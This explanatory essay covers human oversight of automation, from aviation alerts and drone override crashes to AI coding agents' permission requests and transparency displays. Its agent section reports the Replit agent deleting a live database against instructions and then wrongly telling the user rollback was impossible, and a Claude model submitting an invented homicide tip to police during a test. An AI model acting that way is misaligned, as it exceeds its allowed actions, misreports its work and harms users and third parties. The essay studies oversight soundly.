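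Suppose a doctor and a model handle 1,000 cases, 700 routine and 300 unusual. The original model is right on 98 per cent of the routine cases and half of the unusual ones. The doctor has learned this pattern, so she accepts the model's answer on routine cases and decides the unusual ones alone, getting 85 per cent of them right. The table compares the original model with two possible updates, assuming the doctor's habits stay the same.

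| Version | Routine cases right (of 700) | Unusual cases right (of 300) | Model alone | Doctor and model together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 686 | 150 | 83.6% | 94.1% |
| More accurate update | 644 | 270 | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Update with fewer new errors | 679 | 210 | 88.9% | 93.4% |

The more accurate update improves the model by 7.8 percentage points and makes the team 4.2 points worse. If a is the share of cases in which the user accepts the model's answer, m the model's accuracy on those cases and h the user's accuracy on the others, the team's accuracy is

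am + (1 − a)h.

The doctor ignores the new model's answers on unusual cases, so its accuracy there is not in the formula and all of the improvement is wasted. The new errors fall on routine cases, which the doctor no longer checks. Even if the doctor learned to accept every answer from the new model, the team would reach only 91.4 per cent. To do better, the doctor would have to start checking routine cases again, which takes time.

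Bansal and colleagues tested updates in three high-stakes domains and found that current machine learning algorithms did not produce compatible ones. They propose retraining a model with an extra penalty for new errors, meaning mistakes on cases that the old version got right. A simple version of this chooses the model with the lowest value of

all errors + λ × new errors,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the additional mistakes on routine cases are the only new errors. The more accurate update then has 86 errors, 42 of them new, and the other has 111 errors, 7 of them new. With no penalty, the developer would choose the first. If λ is 1, their scores are 128 and 118, so the developer would choose the second, which is better for the team.

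This penalty can keep a less accurate model in use to suit habits that users might soon have changed. It makes most sense when users have long experience with the old version and rarely learn whether a particular answer was right. New users have no such habits, so they may do better with the more accurate model.

### False alarms

Frequent false alarms could teach operators to respond late, or not at all, to a true one, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. In the laboratory study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a cockpit display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less and did better at the tracking task. They may simply have shifted their effort to where it was more useful.

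Air traffic controllers did not show the same effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks and controllers' responses around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45 per cent of the alerts were false, and the rate varied between 28 and 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. A conference paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that higher rates of false alerts were not associated with more cases of aircraft actually coming too close.

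The difference probably comes from what else the operator can see. A controller watches the aircraft on radar and may already know about a conflict, so the alert is not the only source of information. When the geometry of a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied more on the system to detect it but were less likely to act on its alerts. The lack of a cry-wolf effect may therefore not apply to work where the alarm is the main source of information. The conference paper also compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a small effect.

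The rate of false alarms depends on how researchers count them. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in en-route control were nuisances, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. A correct alert can still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the conflict. But a lack of response is ambiguous evidence, because a controller who has stopped listening to alerts also fails to respond.

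*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a far higher rate of false alerts at a West African control centre, where experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts and classed 313 as false. Controllers there received two genuine alerts in 11 months. The American findings come from centres where roughly half the alerts were true, so they give little reason to expect that controllers would respond as well when almost none are.

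### The Watchkeeper overrides

An operator who expects a false alarm may also turn off the protection that comes with it. The crew of Watchkeeper WK031 did this on 16 October 2014, nearly four years before the loss of WK050 at the same airport in west Wales. The civilian crew decided to end a training flight early because thunderstorms were approaching. FlightGlobal reports that they were worried about how the aircraft's laser altimeters would perform over a wet runway. The system would automatically abort the landing if it detected a discrepancy in height.

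The crew therefore selected an "altitude difference override", and then a "master override", which disabled every automatic abort. During the approach, turbulence caused the computer to register contact with the runway while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The computer then pitched the nose down, as it would to slow the aircraft after landing, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The crew's display showed that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency, and their attempt to cut the engine had no effect.

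The crew had a sensible reason to distrust the system's height check. A mistaken abort would have meant another approach with storms nearby, and they could not land the aircraft by hand. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), Watchkeeper's operators control the aircraft only indirectly, through commands to its onboard computer. But the master override removed far more than the height check, and left the crew entirely dependent on the computer to detect when the aircraft was on the ground.

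A second Watchkeeper, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015 with the master override on. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that low cloud reflected the beams of both laser altimeters, so each gave a height of less than a metre when the aircraft was at 325 feet. Without the override, the system would have aborted the landing after a few seconds without further ground contact. With the override on, the system stayed in its approach mode, registered that the aircraft was on the ground and pitched the nose down to put weight on the front wheel.

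The two altimeters agreed because the same cloud had caused errors in both, so comparing them could not have revealed the problem. Waiting for further ground contact was a separate check that could have saved the aircraft. If the override had disabled only the height comparison, that check would have stayed in place, and the crew could have ignored a sensor they doubted and still been able to recover from a false landing.

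## Judging the work of AI agents from permission requests and summaries

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Users may tire of approving each step and, like the Watchkeeper crews, turn off a safeguard.

The user types a request, and the model chooses an action. The surrounding software runs the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. This loop may repeat dozens of times before the model writes a summary. The user could read every step, but mostly judges the agent by the summary and by permission requests, which pause the agent until the user approves an action.

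A pilot can learn an autopilot's fixed set of modes, but the user of an agent that can run any command cannot know in advance everything it might do. Permission requests are of limited help, because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder contains temporary files or the only copy of a project. The agent's summary can give more context, but it comes after the action, and the model that chose the action also writes it.

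### Students and an agent that did not ask

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. The version in the study sent emails and wrote files without showing them to the user first. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account.

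After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, with the tasks in the order every student did them.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
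| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or a request for confirmation. They expected it to send the email, since that was the task, but they also expected it to pause first. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the file.

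Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users accept the work as competent but would not have authorised the action. They distinguish it from automation surprise because the students understood what the agent had done. But the email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain part of the fall in trust.

Trust returned to its earlier level on the next task, faster than it had in Lee's pasteurisation plant. The students may still have distrusted the agent with email while trusting it to compare job offers, which did not commit them to anything. Because the tasks always came in the same order, the study cannot separate the effect of each task from the effect of growing experience.

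The study also cannot show whether the students delegated less afterwards, because they had to use the agent for every task. When the researchers asked about future use, nine said they would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks, and none rejected it entirely. Fifteen wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts, but the researchers did not test whether either would help.

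### Approving without reading

A permission request protects users only if they read it and recognise when the action is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests.

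A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent.

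| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Adding the tester's review to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. If testers had been equally likely to catch any command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed. These commands therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so a person who reviews only commands that the classifier missed may catch a smaller share than the overall 13.6 per cent.

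Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Repetition probably made them less attentive. But testers who clicked quickly may have got through more requests before the dangerous one appeared, so the drop may partly reflect differences between testers.

Reading every request carefully also takes a lot of time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a user spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous request. A user who catches 13.6 per cent of them has to read about 7,400 requests for each one they catch, and a user who catches 5 per cent has to read 20,000. As with silent failures in older equipment, checking less may therefore be sensible, depending on how much harm a missed command would do.

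Many users have themselves reduced the number of permission requests they receive. About half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Some of the rules approve far more than the commands that probably prompted them. For example, a rule that approves every Python program also approves one that deletes files.

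The experiment is a limited guide to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic also used the results to argue for a change to its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The usefulness of auto mode also depends on how often it blocks safe commands.

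Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant permission requests. But he points out that auto mode missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

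### Interrupting instead of approving

Users who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

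Closer attention is a plausible explanation for the higher rate of interruptions, but the rate may instead reflect the lack of another way to stop the agent. A user who approves each action can refuse one, and so has less need to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. Above all, the data do not show how many errors users failed to interrupt.

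In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. A Claude model sorted the interruptions into these categories because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions.

Whether a user can interrupt in time depends on how long the agent's turn lasts and what the agent does. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch closely for that long, and even someone who does cannot take back an email the agent has already sent.

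The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions help when the model is uncertain and asks, but they don't protect against harmful actions it takes without asking. Anthropic did not establish whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

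### Plans and previews

A user who reviews a plan judges a whole course of action before it begins, instead of one command at a time. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They evidently give plans more thought, but the higher rejection rate does not show that they catch more errors. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind about the task.

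Users also easily misjudge how far to trust an agent when its plan looks plausible but contains subtle errors, according to a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju that Pochampally and colleagues summarise. Checking such a plan takes much of the knowledge needed to write a correct one. Doctors have similar difficulty judging how far to trust a language model when its diagnostic advice is wrong.

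The evidence for previews is also mixed. The students wanted to see an email before the agent sent it, and most people can judge whether an email says what they mean. But the permission requests in Anthropic's experiment were also previews that showed the exact command, and 86 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command. Previews probably work better when they are rare and show the consequences in terms the user understands, but neither study tested this.

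### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. The main evidence for what happened next is his posts and screenshots and Replit's public replies, not an experiment or an independent investigation.

On 18 July Lemkin wrote that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. It was the live production database, not a test copy. SFist (2025) reports that his screenshots included messages in which the agent admitted ignoring an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Tom's Hardware quotes other messages in which it said it had "panicked" and run commands without permission.

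Those messages are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of an action without any reliable record of what caused it. The word "panicked" describes how a person might make such a mistake, and would not help an engineer prevent the next one.

The agent also misinformed Lemkin about his options. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had told him it could not roll the database back to an earlier state because it had destroyed all the versions. He then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ on the method, but both contradict the agent.

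This second error could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Trying the rollback was a better check than asking the agent again, because the result did not depend on what the agent said.

Written instructions might not have settled whether the rollback function covered a production database. The Stack quotes a description of the function as covering "any database changes", but the same passage refers to the user's "development environment".

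Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to NDTV, he also said that users could restore a project from backups with one click, and that Replit was working on a mode for planning with the agent without risking their code.

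Separating the databases can protect live data even if the agent ignores instructions and the user misses a dangerous command. Lemkin's instruction to show changes first relied on the model to comply, and the agent could still access the live data. One incident cannot show how often agents delete data or misreport what they have done, and agents have changed a great deal since 2025.

Users may also miss errors in an agent's work even when they look for them. In a 2025 study by Virk and Liu, which Pochampally and colleagues cite, business users who could not program often missed critical flaws in data analyses that an AI had coded, even after an explicit warning that the AI made mistakes.

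### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

If neither a permission request nor a summary alerts anyone to an agent's action, people may discover it only by reading the logs. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly selected web pages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police's notification email went to spam and that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

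Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police criticised the company for the delay. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this type of incident among others. The logs had contained evidence of the false tip for more than two months before anyone at the company acted on it, though a single incident does not show how long such discoveries usually take.

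## Showing what the system is doing and will do next

People are more likely to notice an action like the false homicide tip in time if a system shows its state while they work, signals when that state changes, or shows what it will do next. A signal helps the operator notice a change that has already happened, whereas a forecast lets them compare the system's next action with what they expected while they can still stop it.

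### Cues for touch and peripheral vision

Pilots often miss mode labels because they have to look straight at them, and they are usually looking elsewhere. In *Good vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999), 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed mode without a command. A third had only the usual labels, a third had only a device that vibrated on the wrist, and a third had both.

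Instructors with labels alone noticed 83 per cent of the changes, and those in the other two groups noticed nearly all of them, according to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000). The vibration also sped up responses by about one second for most events and about three seconds in one case. If each change is independent, a pilot who notices 83 per cent of changes has only about a 16 per cent chance of noticing ten in a row.

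The vibrations did not interfere with the instructors' visual tasks. Sarter adds in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that touch had the greatest advantage over visual cues when pilots were busy managing the automation, which is also when they have the least time to look for a label.

*Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) tested two visual signals that pilots could notice without looking directly at them: a more conspicuous version of the mode label and a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Both helped pilots detect more changes and respond faster without harming their other work. But the pilots still missed a considerable number of changes, perhaps partly because the surrounding display made the signals harder to notice, as in the green-box experiment.

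The cues also indicated which of two mode changes had occurred, the lights by colour and the vibrations by their position on the inner or outer wrist. The vibrations were better for getting pilots' attention, but pilots identified the change more accurately with the lights. They misread one of 576 changes with the lights and seven of 168, or about 4 per cent, with the vibrations.

Touch can convey only a little more than this. Gilliland and Schlegel used light taps on the head to inform pilots of threats. People detected every tap, but they identified its position correctly 93 per cent of the time with six possible positions and only 47 per cent with twelve. Identifying the position also made them somewhat worse at other tasks.

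A vibration might have alerted the Watchkeeper crew who missed the message that their aircraft had aborted its landing. It is less clear that one would have helped on Asiana flight 214. The instructors in Sklar and Sarter's study sometimes failed to feel the device when the arm it was on was busy, for example with the controls, and the Asiana captain was moving the thrust levers when the mode changed. A vibration also would not have corrected the captain's belief that the autothrottle would protect the aircraft's speed.

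### Showing what happens next

A signal that correctly shows a system's present state can still leave the operator to work out what will happen next. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an American Airlines MD-82 that took off from St. Louis in 2007 with a valve in an engine's starter stuck open. A light correctly indicated the open valve, but the pilots were not sure how to interpret it and did not turn to the checklist. Moments later the engine fire alarm sounded. The first officer seemed surprised, not having expected that a stuck valve could cause a fire.

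Designers have proposed several ways to make an autopilot's next action easier to see. Vakil, Hansman and Midkiff (1995), in *Impact of vertical situation information on vertical mode awareness*, examined pilots' incident reports and the conventions for mode labels, and concluded that pilots most needed better feedback about climbs and descents. They set out requirements for an electronic display of the aircraft's vertical situation. Such a display could have helped the captain of the simulated MD-88 who accidentally cancelled an instruction to level off at 5,000 feet. If it showed the predicted path from the side, then as soon as the captain turned the wheel, the path would have changed from levelling off at 5,000 feet to climbing past it.

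In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins says that a pilot's job includes anticipating the autopilot's own mode changes, and proposes a graphical interface for managing modes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics it ought to be in pictures* (2000) describes a design by Walmsley that replaces mode labels with pictograms, in which an unbroken line means that no mode change is planned. Pilots who answered an early survey clearly preferred it, and some said it made automatic changes more obvious. But they were looking at still pictures, not flying, so the survey cannot show that they would notice more changes in flight.

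*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency. Nearly half of them used a model with three levels of information about a system's actions, reasons and predictions. In one line of research, drones displayed their past, present or projected flight path. The people supervising them had better situation awareness, reported less workload and began evasive manoeuvres sooner.

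A forecast helps less when people can easily make it themselves. In another experiment in the review, a robot on a simple track reported what it saw and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision, which people could easily have inferred, made no difference to their situation awareness.

Forecasts can also show how close a system is to its limits. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, but can brake only moderately. Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, gave drivers in a simulator a graphic whose shape changed continuously with the distance to the car ahead, the difference in speed and the time left before a collision. In traffic, drivers with the graphic switched off the cruise control before it reached its limits more often than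 drivers without it. When a situation required more braking than the system could provide, drivers with the graphic braked faster and more consistently, and none crashed.

A continuous display shows the margin shrinking before the system reaches its limit, whereas a single warning at the limit would have come when the driver already had to act. The earlier information addresses the problem of the Volvo drivers who waited to see whether their car would brake. However, the driver has to keep looking at the display, or at least glance at it often. The display also depends on the sensors, so if the car does not detect a stationary object, the graphic will show an open road.

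### Automation displays in a nuclear control room

A nuclear power plant has many small automatic devices whose actions operators may never see. For example, an interlock blocks an action until certain conditions are met, and a controller may open a valve to hold a water level steady. An operator who sees only the steady level may not realise how far the controller has opened the valve to maintain it.

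*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automatic devices next to the components they controlled. Further displays let crews monitor the devices in detail, and there were some spoken messages. In the third, a program carried out the plant's procedures, and separate displays showed which step it was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts.

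| | Devices shown beside components (first two experiments) | Program shown on separate displays (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Improved | Got worse |
| Achieving the goals of the task | Improved | No difference |
| Responding to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Workload or perceived difficulty | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment | No difference |

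Van de Merwe and colleagues' review reports these results by measure, and some measures in the middle column come from only one of the two experiments. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when spoken messages covered why something had failed as well as what had failed. However, the operators rated their own awareness, so the messages may have raised their confidence more than their knowledge.

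The third experiment suggests that more information about the automation does not always help. Operators without the extra displays had to judge the program's progress from the plant's readings. Those with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of the information about it, perhaps because they were watching the program instead. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) interprets the result as evidence that such displays can overload operators and distract them from their main work. Distraction fits the data better than overload, because the operators did not report a higher workload.

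The third experiment used a different type of automation from the first two and showed the automation's activity in a different place. If the program's next step had appeared beside the pump or valve it was about to operate, the operators might have been able to follow the program and the plant together. The experiments cannot show whether this would have worked, but a designer could test it cheaply in a simulator.

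Few studies have used people as experienced as these operators. In 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants were not experts in the work they were simulating. For a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment tested whether professionals can understand such a display, but a navigator on watch must also find time to look at it while keeping a lookout and answering the radio.

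### The Army's test of transparency and handoffs

Some automation takes over tasks when it estimates that the operator is overloaded and hands them back later, so the operator needs to keep track of which tasks are currently automated. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to help operators do this. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: watching for warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A program estimated their workload from the state of these jobs and chose which one to automate. The automation did each job about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

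In half the runs, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the program would take over a job or return it. The panel also let the aviators adjust, to some extent, how the program made its decisions. In the other runs, the aviators saw only the switches for the four jobs.

Handoffs were either voluntary or forced. In voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest automating a job, or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In forced handoffs, the program transferred the job automatically and the aviator could not intervene. Every aviator completed a ten-minute run with each of the four combinations. The program sometimes froze the task so that the aviator's situation awareness could be tested with questions.

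Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased the aviators' workload and made it harder for them to predict what would happen. They recommended hiding such information by default and keeping handoffs voluntary, but their averages do not support the first recommendation.

| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
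| Score for watching the warning lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Score for radio calls | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

With the panel, the aviators multitasked more efficiently and were much better at prediction, while their workload ratings hardly changed. The researchers instead concluded that multitasking was better without the panel, possibly because they had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. The reversed multitasking score was higher without the panel, which should have meant worse performance. Unless the averages themselves are wrong, the study gives little reason to hide the panel.

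Aviators seemed to understand the situation less well with the panel, however, mainly when handoffs were forced. The panel also gave them some control over the program, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the information and the control. The questions that tested their understanding also covered more than the automation. In one, aviators had to predict how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating.

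The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. They improved understanding with or without the panel, and scores for radio calls were higher too. Part of the gain in understanding may come from memory. One question was about which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and people probably remember a switch they moved themselves better than one that moved on its own.

Vogl and colleagues also concluded that voluntary handoffs increased trust, which they inferred largely from how little the aviators looked at a task while it was automated. With forced handoffs, the aviators spent 18 per cent of their looking time on the automated fuel task without the panel and 33 per cent with it. With voluntary handoffs, they spent 12 per cent without the panel and 14 per cent with it. But the automation performed only slightly better than a novice and needed some watching, so looking less was not necessarily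 an improvement.

### Offering information before anyone asks

People in a good team often pass on information before a colleague asks for it. Researchers at Arizona State University studied whether software can do the same, using a simulated reconnaissance drone with a crew of three. A human navigator and a human photographer exchanged text messages with a "synthetic pilot", a program that flew the drone.

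Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, summarises an earlier study by McNeese and colleagues that compared crews with a synthetic pilot to two kinds of all-human crew over five missions. Crews with an experienced human pilot performed best. Crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well as crews of three beginners, but their members asked for more information and volunteered less.

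The synthetic pilot did not offer information before its human teammates asked for it, and they seemed to respond by volunteering less themselves. Similarly, in Chiou and Lee's simulation of hospital scheduling, people shared fewer resources with a less cooperative computer agent. If this happens in real work, a system that waits for questions may also receive less information from its operator. The operator might, for example, know that a photograph is no longer needed but not think to mention it.

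The software's behaviour seems to matter more here than the fact that it is software. In another experiment, Demir and Cooke told some pairs of participants that their pilot was synthetic when it was a person. Those participants gave the pilot more suggestions, reported less workload and liked the pilot more than participants who knew the pilot was human.

Lematta then examined how crews with a synthetic pilot coped with failures, which the researchers introduced in both the automation and the synthetic pilot over ten missions. Lematta counted "unique" messages, meaning those with a kind of content, or a combination of sender and recipient, that the crew had not used before. Crews sent more of these in missions with a new type of failure than in other missions, and high-performing crews sent more than middle-performing ones.

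New ways of communicating may have helped the better crews to solve problems. But Lematta sorted the crews by their performance afterwards, so crews that were coping well may also have had more time to try something new. The failures also forced some new messages, such as reports of a broken display. The result still suggests that a system that accepts only a fixed set of messages could prevent its operators from improvising when they most need to.

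### The cost of too many messages

On 4 November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier and colleagues describe how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts about the engines, hydraulics, electrics, brakes, fuel and flight controls. Each alert came with actions for the crew to take, often ones they had already taken. Meanwhile, a fuel leak was making the aircraft more and more unbalanced.

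The crew could not plan the emergency landing until they set the list aside and worked out which systems still functioned. They then landed safely. Better sensors would not have solved the problem, because the alerts reported real damage. The crew needed a summary of what the aircraft could still do, which the alerting software could not produce because it handled each failure separately.

Even in ordinary work, each message takes attention from something else. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, only two experiments found that transparency increased workload, and in one of them the likely reason was the extra text that people had to read. But most of the reviewed experiments gave participants a limited task with little else happening, and none involved the crew of a badly damaged aircraft or anyone in a comparable situation.

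The timing of a message also matters. Sarter describes an experiment in which McFarlane compared ways of interrupting people. People dealt promptly with messages that interrupted them immediately, but made more errors in the work they had been doing. When they could choose when to respond, they were more accurate at continuous tasks but risked leaving a message too long. A system could therefore interrupt immediately for an engine fire and let a routine mode change wait, provided its designers have judged correctly which changes are routine.

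*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that covered many types of transparency, including displays of raw data and of the system's confidence. Transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate and moderately faster, and improved their situation awareness. It also made them depend more on the automation, which helps when the automation is right and could explain part of the gain in accuracy.

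### Explaining only what is likely to surprise

*Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018), by Gervasio, Myers and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, proposes a way to limit the number of messages a system sends. Most systems that can explain themselves do so only when a user asks, which is often after the surprise. The proposed system compares the action it is about to take with what the user probably expects, and explains the action beforehand only if the two differ.

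The benefit depends on how well the system predicts surprise. Suppose that reading a message costs the operator c, that an unannounced action would surprise them with probability q, and that a surprise does harm H. If the message always prevents the surprise, it is worth sending when

qH > c.

Suppose c is 1, H is 50, and a system takes 200 actions in a shift. Twenty of the actions each have a 10 per cent chance of surprising the operator, and the other 180 each have a 1 per cent chance.

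| Policy | Cost of reading | Surprises expected | Harm from surprises | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce nothing | 0 | 3.8 | 190 | 190 |
| Announce everything | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Announce the 20 likeliest surprises | 20 | 1.8 | 90 | 110 |

The selective policy is clearly the best of the three, and announcing everything is slightly worse than announcing nothing. But the selective policy still leaves nearly half the surprises, because it leaves many actions unannounced and each has a small chance of surprising the operator. The operator still needs a display to consult when something unannounced happens. The policy also assumes that H is the same for every action. If one of the 180 could cause a crash, the system should announce it even at a 1 per cent chance of surprise.

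Predicting what will surprise the user is the main difficulty. Lematta notes that explaining unexpected behaviour may require understanding what a teammate expected. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the system would have to track p, the user's belief about the machine's state, as well as the state itself. It could infer some of this from the user's actions, training and acknowledged messages, but it cannot detect that a pilot looked at a label and misunderstood it. A designer who is wrong about what users believe may also build that mistake into the prediction, so that the system gives no explanation when one would help most.

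Skraaning and colleagues accept that it is sometimes right for automation to work invisibly rather than let operators see how it works. For example, electronic stability control corrects a car's skid by itself and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers its inner workings.

Boeing similarly treated MCAS on the 737 MAX as a reliable function that would work in the background. According to Skraaning and colleagues, early design documents show that Boeing considered a light to alert pilots if MCAS failed. Boeing later came to consider MCAS part of another system that adjusts the trim, and combined the two failure lights. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that invisible automation might have been acceptable if MCAS had compared several sensors and the cockpit had shown pilots the problem more clearly. A system that used Boeing's assumptions to predict when pilots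 would be surprised would probably not have alerted them either, because Boeing did not expect pilots to need to know about MCAS.

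## Showing why, and how sure the system is

A designer who cannot predict what will surprise operators can show them the reasons for each recommendation and how confident the system is in it. Operators can use this information to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Such displays helped a great deal in some experiments but made no difference or did harm in others.

### Three levels of transparency

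*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the model that many of these experiments are based on. The model's three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. The table illustrates each level with an invented route planner.

| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed action | "Take the detour" |
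| 2 | The reasons for the action and the constraints on it | "Fog on the main road" |
| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Adds about ten minutes, but traffic data are incomplete" |

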